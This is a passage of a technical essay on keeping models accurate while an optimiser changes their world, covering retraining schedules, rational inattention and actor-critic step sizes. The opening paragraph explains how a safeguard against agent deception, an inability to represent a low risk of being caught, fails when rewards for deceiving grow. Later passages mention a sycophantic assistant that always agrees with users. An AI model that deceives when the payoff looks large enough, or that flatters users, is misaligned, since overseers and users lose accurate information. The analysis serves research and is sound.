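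Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that cannot represent a low risk of being caught. This safeguard depends on the payoffs staying the same. If the reward for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, deception would look worthwhile at any risk below 0.9, and an agent that could not represent a risk below 0.5 would no longer be safe. The limit can therefore stop working when an optimiser gains access to larger rewards, even if its beliefs don't change.

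### Limited memory in a large world

The seller and the assistant could each avoid their mistake with a slightly richer model. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis describes a more general limit. It holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent must rely on approximations even as computers improve. Lewandowski and colleagues' proof about agents computed inside their environments supports part of this hypothesis, since it applies to agents of every size. A navigation app's computer, for example, is a small part of a town that also contains drivers who respond to the app's next forecast.

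A limited model can represent only part of the world, and the optimiser's actions can change which part is best to represent. Suppose daily travel time has a standard deviation of 8 minutes on the highway and 2 minutes on the back road, and the app can store three bits a day about the two times. If the times are Gaussian and independent, R bits can at best divide a variance by 4<sup>R</sup>. The best split gives 2.5 bits to the highway and 0.5 to the back road, which leaves a mean squared error of 2 on each. (Fractions of a bit are possible if the app encodes many days together.) With two bits or fewer, the best split gives them all to the highway.

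Now suppose the app starts diverting traffic, and the back road becomes as unpredictable as the highway.

| Bits for highway and back road | Total squared error before diversions | Total squared error after diversions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 34 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.1 | 4 |

After the diversions, the old split does badly, and even the best three-bit split leaves four times the original error. Getting the error back down to 4 takes five bits. The app's memory is the same size as before, but its own actions have increased how much it needs to store.

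### When a model stops being able to learn

A model can also lose the ability to use some of its capacity. Many neural networks contain units that output a sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's sum is wx + b, with w = 1 and the input x always between 0 and 1. If one large update moves b to −2, the unit outputs zero for every x. A small change to w or b then makes no difference to the output, so gradient descent leaves both unchanged. The unit still takes up memory but no longer learns, unless its inputs change enough to make the sum positive again.

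In machine learning, loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It lowers the update rate η. In the snowfall example, where the highway slows by half a minute per step, a fall in η from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise the lag from 2.5 minutes to 25.

A developer can tell whether a network has trouble learning or suffers from approximation error by training a newly initialised copy of it on the same recent data. If the new copy fits much better, the design can represent the current world and the old network has trouble learning it. If both fit equally badly despite ample data and training, the design is the more likely cause. Resetting inactive units can restore some ability to learn, but the reset units have to learn from scratch.

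### Whether larger models solve the problem

A larger model helps most when it adds the missing relationship and that relationship can be learned from the data. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Performance varies at random, so a better one usually follows a bad one, and the instructor wrongly concludes that criticism works. One extra parameter, for how much one performance carries over to the next, would let the instructor learn that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

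The larger model need not be correct. In another of their examples, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income. In thousands of dollars, suppose the tax on income x is 0.005x² and the effort of earning x costs another 0.005x². The best income is 50, which gives a net benefit of 25. A worker who assumes that every dollar is taxed at the average rate ends up earning 66.7, with a net benefit of 22.2. A worker who fits a straight line with its own intercept is also wrong about the tax, but chooses 50 because the line has the right slope at the income actually earned. That line would still underestimate the tax on an income of 100 by 12.5, so it is reliable only for small changes in income.

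A learner may not find the truth even if its model can represent it. Esponda and Pouzo show that if some setting of the model matches the truth and the data single out one prediction for every action, including those not taken, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium with correct beliefs. Without such data, the learner can stay wrong about actions it never takes. Giving the sycophantic assistant separate parameters for agreement and correction would remove the false tie between them, but an assistant that always agreed would still have no data on correction. It would also have to correct users sometimes to get that data.

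Extra capacity may also come with a more powerful optimiser that acts over a wider range. If the model of x² uses n straight lines to cover a range of width W, its largest error is W²/(8n²). Doubling the number of lines cuts the error to a quarter, but if the optimiser also doubles its range, the error stays the same. With ten variables that interact in no simple pattern, doubling the range of each can require about 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as many pieces to keep the error the same. Many real systems have more structure. For example, if the effects of the ten variables add up, doubling the pieces for each variable is enough.

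Other actors can become more capable too. If a rival navigation app improves its model, the first app must predict drivers who follow a more complicated set of recommendations. Adding capacity to a model therefore reduces its approximation error only if its capacity grows faster than the demands that the optimiser and those who respond to it place on the model.

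## What it costs to keep a model current

In practice, each revision of a model takes money, time and sometimes the patience of the people who use it. The navigation app's rule leaves this out and revises the model at every step. Even a model with enough capacity and information may fall behind because its owner can't revise it often enough.

### What an update uses up

An update starts with fresh data. A navigation app gets travel times free from drivers on busy roads, but somebody has to make test trips on a back road that no one uses. Many models also need labels, the correct answers that they learn to predict. A bank sees a card payment at once but may learn only weeks later that it was fraudulent. For systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) identifies new reference answers as the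 dominant recurring cost of supervised retraining when users' questions change.

Computation is the most visible cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also count the need for experts to clean the data and deploy the model, and the higher risk of any new model. Somebody also has to validate the new model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, report that the European Union treated each updated medical risk score as a new score that needed its own approval, while US regulators let developers update without seeking new approval.

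Some data come only from deliberate experiments, and these can be the most burdensome to collect. Doctors use the ASPRE score to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder, and prescribe aspirin if the risk is high. Aspirin prevents some cases, so a score retrained on the outcomes would underestimate the risk for women who need treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose training the new score only on a holdout set, a group of patients for whom doctors don't calculate the score. These patients get less well-targeted treatment, but if the group is too small, the new score is inaccurate for everyone else. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined harm to a population of size N can grow as slowly as N<sup>2/3</sup>. A population 1,000 times as large then has 100 times the harm, or a tenth as much per person. If doctors never update the score,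 or update it on treated patients, the harm per person doesn't fall.

Updating the model can also disrupt people who rely on the old one, even when the new one is more accurate. Drivers have learned which of the app's recommendations to ignore, and a delivery firm may have built its timetable around the app's usual errors.

### The best interval between refreshes

Suppose the world state takes a random step up or down each time, with variance σ², and a refresh costs c and resets the tracking error to zero. The cost c is in units of squared error, so c = 50 means that a refresh costs as much as a squared error of 50 lasting one step. After j steps without a refresh, the expected squared error is jσ². Over an interval of τ steps it climbs from zero to τσ², so it averages about τσ²/2, and the refresh adds c/τ per step:

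cost per step = c/τ + σ²τ/2

The derivative with respect to τ is zero when c/τ² = σ²/2, which gives the best interval:

τ = √(2c/σ²)

At this interval, the cost per step is √(2cσ²), split equally between refreshes and error. With c = 50 and σ² = 0.01, the best interval is 100 steps and the cost is 1 per step.

If the optimiser becomes more active and quadruples σ² to 0.04, the best interval falls to 50 steps and the cost rises to 2. The owner pays twice as much for refreshes as before, and the average squared error still doubles. Keeping the old accuracy would take a refresh every 25 steps, which would quadruple refresh spending.

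The calculation changes if the world moves steadily in one direction by v per step. The squared error after j steps is then v²j², which averages v²τ²/3 over the interval, and the best interval is

τ = (3c/(2v²))<sup>1/3</sup>

The table shows both kinds of movement with c = 50, and what happens if the owner gets the interval wrong.

| Movement of the world | Best interval | Cost per step | Cost at half the interval | Cost at twice the interval |
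|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, σ² = 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Random, σ² = 0.04 | 50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Steady, v = 0.01 | 91 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Steady, v = 0.02 | 57 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 2.18 |

When the movement is random, refreshing the model twice as often as necessary is as bad as refreshing it half as often as necessary. When the drift is steady, refreshing too late is worse than refreshing too early, because the squared error grows faster the longer the owner waits.

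### Slow refreshes and refreshes that provoke a response

The world keeps changing while engineers train and test a new model. If this takes L steps, the model is already L steps out of date on release, which adds σ²L to the cost per step however often the owner refreshes it. With L = 80 and σ² = 0.01, the total cost is 1.8.

If σ² then rises to 0.04, the best interval between refreshes is 50 steps, but a team that can run only one refresh at a time must wait 80. The cost triples to 5.4. Letting refreshes overlap would lower it only to 5.2, because most of the cost comes from the age of the data. Halving the time each refresh takes would lower it to 3.6.

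Retraining on a fixed schedule can make the delay worse. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated retraining schedules with a limited budget and a rule that each retraining had to finish before the next could start. One schedule called for retraining every 500 steps, but at the slowest setting in the main experiments, a new model took 520 steps to arrive. Each retraining therefore blocked the next scheduled one, leaving about half the budget unused.

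Refreshing the model may also change the world. Spammers might probe every new version of a filter for gaps, however small the revision. If each release shifts their messages by an amount with variance J, it adds J to the average squared error at any refresh interval, because the shift happens after the model's data was collected and lasts until the next refresh. With J = 2, the cost in the original example rises from 1 to 3, but the best interval is still 100 steps. If the disruption passes quickly, as when drivers need a few days to get used to a new version, it acts like a higher c. A disruption that added 150 to the original c of 50 would double the best interval to 200 steps and the cost to 2.

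If the response grows with the size of the revision, it is better to refresh the model more often instead, because smaller revisions cause smaller responses. Suppose the target moves by s units for each unit the model moves, as in the section on repeated retraining. The average cost is then the same as if σ² were (1 + s²)/(1 − s²) times as large. At s = 0.5, the best interval falls to 77 steps and the cost rises to 1.3. At s = 0.9, the best interval is 32 steps and the cost is 3.1. Once |s| reaches 1, the revisions grow without limit at any interval if each refresh closes the whole gap.

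### Planners who ration their attention

Economists have used the cost of information to explain why prices react slowly to news. In *Inattentive Producers*, Reis (2006) considers a firm that must pay to acquire, absorb and process information. He shows that the firm rationally ignores news between occasional updates. He derives how long the firm should wait between updates, what determines that wait, and when the firm would rather fix its price in the meantime than the quantity it sells. He also derives the aggregate behaviour of many such firms.

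The refresh formula assumes that updates come at constant intervals. Irregular updates with the same average interval leave a model more out of date. With σ² = 0.01, updating every 100 steps gives an average squared error of 0.5. Alternating between intervals of 50 and 150 steps raises it to 0.625, because most of the time falls within the long intervals. *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* makes a related point about whole economies. In such models, a change in monetary policy has large real effects only if the time between firms' observations is long, highly variable or both.

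In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) instead assumes that decision-makers can observe all the time, but only through a channel that carries a finite number of bits. He shows that this constraint can play much the same role as noisy observations or adjustment costs in standard control problems. In his survey *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*, Sims (2010) suggests that it could provide a single explanation for several of the delays that matter in macroeconomics and finance.

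In the random-walk example, a model limited to R bits per step can correct at most a fraction 1 − 2<sup>−2R</sup> of the gap between its estimate and the true value at each step. At 0.014 bits per step, that fraction is about 2%, and the average squared error is 0.5. A planner who closes the whole gap every 100 steps has the same average error, but its estimate jumps at each refresh and doesn't change in between.

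When the optimiser quadruples σ², how much a slow model's error grows depends on whether it is slow by choice or because it can't process more. A planner that weighs error against the resources each refresh uses will refresh twice as often, and its average squared error doubles. A model limited to a fixed number of bits still corrects 2% of the gap per step, and its squared error quadruples.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent has limited attention or faces a cost of changing its actions. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, prove that in a broad class of cases a limit on information makes the best actions take separate values, even when nothing else in the problem is discrete. A shop that only ever charges a few different prices may therefore have limited attention and no cost of changing prices.

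### Deciding when to retrain

An owner who can see the model's error can refresh when the error gets too large, rather than at fixed intervals. In the original example, refreshing whenever the error reaches 1.32 in either direction costs 0.58 per step, compared with 1 for the best fixed interval. The owner refreshes every 173 steps on average, and never when the model is still accurate. But in practice the owner sees only noisy losses and has to infer from them whether the world has changed.

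*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) turns this into a rule for deciding under uncertainty. The owner should retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

Here P(shift) is the probability that the world has changed, churn cost is the loss from an unnecessary retraining, including the risk that the new model is worse, and bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model. If churn cost is 50 and bias cost is 200, the owner should retrain once a shift is more than 25% likely. The paper recommends raising the estimated probability around known interventions such as product launches and price changes. Some of these will be the optimiser's own actions, which are known before any data arrive.

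Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, count only the errors that matter to current users. An estate agent whose customers ask about mansions gains little from retraining when the prices of studio flats change. Their algorithm, CARA, estimates how much the loss near current queries has risen since the last training. It retrains when this staleness cost passes a threshold, when its running total does, or at a fixed frequency, and it chooses the settings that minimise total cost on past data. If the world follows a random walk, the expected squared error accumulated over the best retraining interval equals c, the cost of one retraining, so it is reasonable to retrain when the running total reaches c. Under steady drift, the right total is c/2.

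Regol and colleagues add a forecast. They define α as the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and minimise

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

They also prove that if training on one more period's data changes the error rate by at most L, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 10, L = 0.01 and α = 0.9, this limit is about 0.5, so the best schedule has no retrainings.

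The UPF method fits a small regression to the results of past models, of which there may be only 10 or 20, and forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models that haven't been trained yet. From these forecasts it calculates one distribution of total future cost for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. It retrains if retraining has the lower 95th-percentile cost.

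They tested UPF on two synthetic datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game critics and wildlife photographs. The comparison included three drift detectors, which retrain whenever a statistical test finds a change, the three versions of CARA, and an oracle that knew every future error rate. Across a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. UPF beat the next best method by 8% on one synthetic dataset, 5% on electricity prices and less than 0.5% on three others. It won by 18% on the wildlife photographs, but that result comes from only three trials.

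The electricity results show how the methods' behaviour changes with the cost of retraining. ADWIN, one of the drift detectors, is used here in its more cautious setting.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
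| Oracle | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN doesn't account for the cost of retraining, so it retrains as often when retraining is expensive as when it is cheap. UPF comes very close to the oracle when retraining is expensive, but when retraining is cheap, UPF retrains less than half as often as it should.

Dasari's experiments are less favourable to retraining on a trigger. They comprised 3,933 runs of a simple linear classifier on synthetic data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. When the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both an error threshold and ADWIN under sudden and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data and by up to 27 on the intrusion records. The error threshold used most of its retraining budget responding to noise before the drift began, and ADWIN failed to detect gradual drift. The triggers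 did better than the schedule only when the data alternated between two states.

The timing of retraining hardly mattered when the classifier also made a small correction after every example. In 54 comparisons, no retraining schedule differed from never retraining by a margin Dasari had defined in advance as practically significant. But the simulation supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction. A bank that waits weeks to learn about a fraud can't make such corrections in time.

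How well a fixed update schedule works also depends on how often the information is requested and how much computation each update takes. *Towards Optimal Tradeoff Between Data Freshness and Update Cost in Information-update Systems* (2022) finds that fixed update times do poorly when requests are rare, because the data may already be old when someone asks for them. *The Challenger* (2025) considers training that takes more computation as data accumulate. If one example arrives per step and each retraining uses every example so far, retraining every 100 steps means processing 505,000 examples by step 10,000. Retraining at steps 100, 200, 400 and so on, doubling each time, means processing only 12,700, but the latest model is then 3,600 steps old, so this schedule makes sense only if the world is changing more and more slowly.

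*Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026) considers devices that hold copies of a model on a central server. Each device gets a new copy when the server's parameters have moved a threshold distance from its own, rather than on a fixed schedule. If the parameters move a total distance V over H rounds, each new copy costs c, and each unit of distance costs at most L per round, the best threshold is √(cV/(LH)) and the total cost is at most 2√(LcHV). As with dynamic regret, the average cost per round approaches zero only if the total movement grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

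The models in these experiments could not affect the recorded datasets. A flight in the records was late or on time regardless of which model made the prediction, so retraining never changed the data for the next round. The measured gains are therefore evidence only about exogenous drift, meaning change that the model did not cause.

### When trying a model means switching to it

If the owner can judge a model only by deploying it, switching costs also limit how much the owner can learn. For example, changing a website's content annoys its users, and a factory has to reconfigure its production line to make a switch. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a small server that can store only a few prediction models and has to download another to replace one.

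The batching method that helps a learner cope with delayed effects also limits the cost of switching, because the learner keeps each choice for a whole block of steps. Higher switching costs make the best blocks longer, which gives the learner fewer chances to try something else. Over a million steps, with constants set to one, the best blocks allow at most about 6,300 switches at a cost of 1 each, but only about 460 at a cost of 50. An algorithm designed for free switching can do much worse. Dekel and colleagues prove that if it guarantees regret of order √T over T steps without switching costs, some sequence of losses forces it to switch on the order of T times, up to logarithmic factors.

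Gan proves that blocks aren't quite the best strategy. With K actions and a switching price of 1, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee is of order

K<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>/log<sup>2/3</sup>(2 + T/K)

or T if that is smaller. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within each block and gives the most weight to losses just before and just after a switch. Rush-hour traffic, for instance, affects both options, but it changes little between neighbouring moments, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. For two actions and a million steps, the logarithm divides the bound by about 5.6, though unknown constants could cancel this gain in practice.

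The penalty shrinks if the learner sees the losses of all its options. Dekel and colleagues report that regret of order √T is then achievable even with switching costs, as long as the sequence of losses is fixed in advance. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) finds that when the learner gets only some extra observations, the benefit goes through a phase transition as their number increases, rather than growing smoothly.

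A company can often test a new model by running it in the background and scoring its forecasts against what happens, without showing them to anyone. This works as well as deployment for a snow forecast, because the forecast doesn't change the snowfall. But drivers respond to travel-time forecasts, so the test only shows how well the new model predicts traffic shaped by the old one. To find out how drivers would respond to the new forecasts, the company has to release them and pay for the switch.

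## Slowing or simplifying what the model must follow

An owner who can't revise a model more often can reduce how much change it has to follow. The optimiser causes some of that change, so slowing the optimiser makes the model lag less. The owner can also use actions to hold parts of the world still, which leaves the model less to predict.

### The largest action a model can follow

If an optimiser takes u units of action per step and each unit moves the world by g, the lag settles at (d + gu)/η. To keep the lag within a tolerance ε, the action must satisfy

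u ≤ (ηε − d)/g

The model can follow movement of at most ηε per step within the tolerance. Exogenous drift takes up d of that, and the optimiser can use the rest. With η = 0.1, ε = 0.5, d = 0.01 and g = 0.2, the limit is 0.05 per step. Drift takes up 0.01, and the remaining 0.04 allows u = 0.2.

Doubling the update rate more than doubles the limit, to 0.45, because the drift stays the same. If the drift exceeds 0.05 per step, the model falls too far behind even when the optimiser does nothing. Feedback from errors also lowers the limit, because it reduces the net correction from η to η − k. The limit is 0.075 at k = 0.05 and zero at k = 0.08.

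The optimiser can exceed the limit briefly. If the error starts at 0.1, the lag that drift alone causes, two steps at u = 1 raise it to 0.48, but a third would raise it to 0.64, so the optimiser has to pause after two steps while the model catches up. Bursts don't allow more action overall, because the average error depends on the average action, which still can't exceed 0.2.

Slowing the optimiser can make the model more accurate than faster updating can. In the snowfall example, no constant update rate brought the typical error below 2.7 minutes. If half the drift had come from the optimiser's own lorries, taking them off the road would have reduced the error to 2.1 minutes, at an update rate of about 0.2.

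The limit keeps the model accurate but doesn't protect the world. The app, for example, kept track of the highway even as its lorries wore the road down. If the changes are damaging, the owner needs a separate limit on the total change.

### An actor that waits for its critic

Actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, apply the same idea inside a learning program. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation if the policy stays the same. In the terms used so far, the critic is the model and the actor is the optimiser.

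After each action, a standard version of the program computes a surprise:

reward − average reward + value of the new situation − value of the old one

Suppose the average reward is 1, and an action earns nothing but leads from a situation with a critic value of 5 to one with a value of 7. The surprise is 0 − 1 + 7 − 5 = 1. Since this is positive, the program raises the critic's value for the old situation and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action.

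The values the critic must learn change when the actor changes, even if the environment's laws are fixed. For example, the value of reaching a junction depends on which way the actor turns there.

In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis analysed methods in which the critic learns on a faster timescale than the actor, meaning that the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's approaches zero. In *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, Borkar (1997) studied the general problem of two linked quantities that are updated at different speeds using noisy data.

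The formula for lag shows why this works. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that the critic's target moves at most L times as far as the actor. If the actor's steps are at most αG long, the target moves by at most LGα per step. The critic corrects a fraction of about λβ of its error, where λ is larger when the actor explores more thoroughly. Dividing movement by correction, as in d/η, gives a lag of at most about

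(LG/λ) × (α/β)

As α/β approaches zero, so does the lag. The actor then gets nearly correct information about how to improve.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) applies Borkar's theorem to a method that also penalises risk, and lists the theorem's requirements. For every fixed actor, the critic must have a single stable resting point, and that point must change continuously as the actor changes. If that point could jump, a tiny change in the actor could leave the critic far from its target.

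Slowing the actor too much wastes time, so Wu and colleagues look for the best balance between the actor's and critic's step sizes. They shrink the actor's step size as t<sup>−3/5</sup> and the critic's as t<sup>−2/5</sup>. With constants set to one, the actor's steps are a quarter as large as the critic's after 1,000 steps and about a sixteenth as large after a million. Under this schedule, the critic's squared errors from noise and from lag shrink at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

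They measure success by the slope of performance, which is zero when no small change to the policy would help. It takes on the order of ε<sup>−2.5</sup> samples to bring the squared slope down to ε plus whatever error remains because the critic can't represent the true values. If ε is 0.01 and the constants are one, that is 100,000 samples.

Both step sizes shrink towards zero, which is safe only because the environment's laws stay fixed. If those laws drifted, a critic with ever smaller steps would fall further and further behind. The designer would have to keep the critic's step size β above some minimum and accept a permanent lag.

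*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the speeds, so that the policy changes quickly and the value estimates change slowly. The policy then has time to become nearly the best response to the current estimates, and the estimates move towards the values of the best possible policy, which are constant in a fixed environment. A slow model can therefore work with a fast optimiser if the quantity it estimates doesn't depend on the optimiser's current policy.

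### Actors and critics at similar speeds

Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, object that the two-speed method slows the actor artificially and that programmers seldom use it. They keep the ratio α/β constant and prove that the errors still shrink if the ratio is below a threshold. Their method needs about ε<sup>−2</sup> samples. In the same example that is 10,000, a tenth of the earlier number.

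A constant ratio can work because the actor slows down by itself as it approaches a policy that no small change would improve. Its steps depend on the slope of performance, which flattens there, so its average movement shrinks and the critic can catch up.

Chen and Zhao's proof needs stronger assumptions. Like Wu and colleagues, they assume that every policy explores enough, that the effect of the starting point fades quickly under every policy, and that the chance of each action varies smoothly with the actor's parameters. They also assume that the long-run share of time spent in each situation varies smoothly with those parameters, which makes the critic's target move smoothly too.

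Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε<sup>−2</sup> Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, show more directly how the two errors interact. Let V be the actor's distance from the best policy and W the critic's error. Each shrinks by itself but adds to the other. For example, suppose that

V(t+1) = 0.98 V(t) + 0.05 W(t)

W(t+1) = 0.90 W(t) + 0.01 V(t)

Adding the two lines gives 0.99 V(t) + 0.95 W(t), so the total falls by at least 1% per step. Each error shrinks on its own by more than it adds to the other, a condition Hamza and Chen call cross-domination. A faster actor moves the critic's target more. If the 0.01 rose to 0.05, both errors would eventually grow by about 0.4% per step.

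Hamza and Chen reach the best possible dependence on accuracy, apart from logarithmic factors, with a much weaker assumption about exploration. They assume that some policy can get from any situation to any other, but the actor never has to use it. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), the first convergence proof for an actor and critic that learn at similar speeds guaranteed only that the method would end up near an optimum.

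The weaker assumption is enough because a separate, fixed policy collects the data and tries every action with some probability, so the actor can't cut off the critic's data. The method also stores a separate value for every combination of situation and action, so it has no approximation error. A navigation app has neither advantage, because its recommendations determine which roads supply data and it can't store a value for every state of the traffic. The safe ratio also depends on how the environment works, which the designer may not know.

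### How far one update can move behaviour

A small step in an actor's parameters can change its behaviour a great deal. Suppose a program takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the top two estimates are 5.00 and 4.99. An update that lowers the first and raises the second by just over 0.005 each can reverse the choice.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens in two programs that choose actions this way, which they trained on 15 Atari games. After a single update, the preferred action changed in about 9% of situations for one program and 6% for the other. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, and the median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate of roughly 10% per update, a program that makes ten million updates changes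 its preferred action about a million times in each situation.

Most of these changes did not improve the policy. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, about 5% of preferences still changed with every update. The churn continued when Schaul and colleagues held either the data or the learning targets fixed. It fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear method, and also fell with a learning rule that widened the gaps between the estimated values. They conclude that the most likely cause is deep learning with noisy updates.

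A designer who wants to limit an optimiser's pace should therefore measure changes in its actions as well as in its parameters. Switching between two actions of nearly equal value may reduce reward only slightly, but the new action can lead to different situations and so produce different data.

The churn also makes the program try new things, so reducing it can hurt performance. Schaul and colleagues had one program act on an older copy of its network, renewed every 120,000 frames of the game. Performance fell in some games, and it often collapsed when they also removed the program's deliberate random actions. Renewing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so behaviour could change far less often than the network did.

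The programs had only 1.7 and 5.5 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the idea to programs that train a policy and a value estimate on small batches of data. Each update also changes the outputs for situations outside the batch. The changed values then alter the policy, which alters the values in turn, and this chain biases later updates. Churn can thus help a program explore while making its estimates less reliable.

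### Keeping a policy close to its model's data

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict the environment and then improves its policy partly on simulated experience. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that are rare in the model's training data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive a limit on how much this can reduce the real return, which is the total reward with later rewards counting for less:

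real return ≥ predicted return − C

C = 2γr(ε<sub>m</sub> + 2ε<sub>π</sub>)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε<sub>π</sub>/(1 − γ)

Here r is the largest reward, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>. The model error, ε<sub>m</sub>, is how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the real ones in situations that the old policy visited. The policy shift, ε<sub>π</sub>, is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any situation. Both ε<sub>m</sub> and ε<sub>π</sub> lie between 0 and 1.

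With γ = 0.9, r = 1 and both errors at 0.01, C is 5.8, of which 1.8 comes from the model error and 4.0 from the policy shift. The highest possible return is 10, so the predicted return has to rise by more than half the maximum to guarantee any real improvement. At γ = 0.99, C is 598 and the highest possible return is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Policy churn can also make the bound too loose to guarantee improvement, because ε<sub>π</sub> is 1 if a policy always takes its preferred action and that action changes in even one situation.

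Janner and colleagues reduce the accumulation of errors by starting each simulation from a real recorded situation and running it for only k steps. If ε′ is the model's error in situations that the new policy visits, the penalty simplifies to

2r [γ<sup>k</sup>ε<sub>π</sub>/(1 − γ)² + kε′/(1 − γ)]

The first term is the loss from using starting points that the old policy chose. This loss shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but the loss from model errors grows. An extra step is worthwhile as long as γ<sup>k</sup>ε<sub>π</sub> is greater than ε′. With γ = 0.99 and ε<sub>π</sub> = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε′ is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If ε′ is above 0.1, the program shouldn't use the model at all.

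A more cautious version of the bound replaces ε′ with ε<sub>m</sub> + 2ε<sub>π</sub>, which is always greater than ε<sub>π</sub>, so the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error grows in practice by training models on data from one policy and testing them on later ones. The error increased as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly for models with more training data. Collecting more data under the current policy can thus make a larger policy change safe.

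They then tested short simulations on standard control tasks with simulated bodies. On the four-legged Ant task, their method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper task, single-step simulations gave much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the policy less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

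The method made 20 to 40 policy updates for every real step, more than model-free methods can usually make without becoming unstable. Short simulations therefore let the optimiser learn quickly while staying close to real data. But the simulated bodies obeyed fixed physical laws, so the experiments don't show how long a simulation should be when the policy changes those laws.

Leaving the data is also a concern when a policy trains against a reward model, a learned estimate of what people approve of. In adaptive control, the windsurfer approach makes small changes to the controller as a similar precaution.

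### Making the world easier to predict

All of these methods slow the optimiser or keep it near its data. An optimiser can also act to reduce d, the movement that comes from outside. *Why Alignment Risk Might Peak Before ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a forum essay, argues that control becomes easier than prediction as an environment becomes more complex, because the effort needed to predict rises steeply with the number of variables, while the effort needed to control a small area stays about the same. It points out that people found it easier to develop agriculture than to predict the weather, and that scientists hold conditions fixed in experiments so that they don't have to model everything.

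The essay calls this step a conjecture and doesn't measure the effort that prediction or control takes. It accepts that prediction probably takes less effort than control in simple environments. The conjecture holds best when one barrier blocks many disturbances. If ten weather conditions can each be present or absent and they all interact, a model may have to cover 1,024 combinations, whereas a single greenhouse can keep out all ten. But if every disturbance needs its own countermeasure, control takes more effort too. By Ashby's law, guaranteeing the same outcome can take as many different actions as there are disturbances.

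To hold an unstable variable steady, a controller also needs at least log<sub>2</sub> a bits of information per step, where a is the factor by which the variable grows each step if left alone. A passive change to the world, such as a wall or a speed limit, can remove this requirement by lowering a. If a falls from 2 to 0.9, the minimum falls from one bit per step to zero.

Making the world more predictable can make it worse. The app that sent all 1,000 drivers down the highway forecast every trip perfectly but added six minutes a day to each driver's travel time. Suppose a canteen sells ten dishes and earns 200 a day, but throws away food worth 40 because it can't predict the demand for each dish. If it sold only one dish, it might waste 4 but earn only 120. A manager who looked only at forecasting errors would choose the single dish, even though profit would fall from 160 to 116. Simplifying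 therefore helps only if the objective includes what is lost, such as drivers' time or the canteen's sales.

Control can also make a model less useful in an emergency. As the bursting controllers showed, a steady output carries little information about how a system behaves when that output changes. A greenhouse owner who keeps the temperature steady may know little about how the plants would cope with frost, but will need to know this when the heating fails.

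Other people and programs may resist being controlled. Suppose each unit of control removes c from the drift, but the response to it adds g. The lag is then

(d − cu + gu)/η

With η = 0.1 and d = 0.06, the lag without control is 0.6. The table shows the effect of u = 0.1 when c = 0.3.

| Resistance g | Lag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 |

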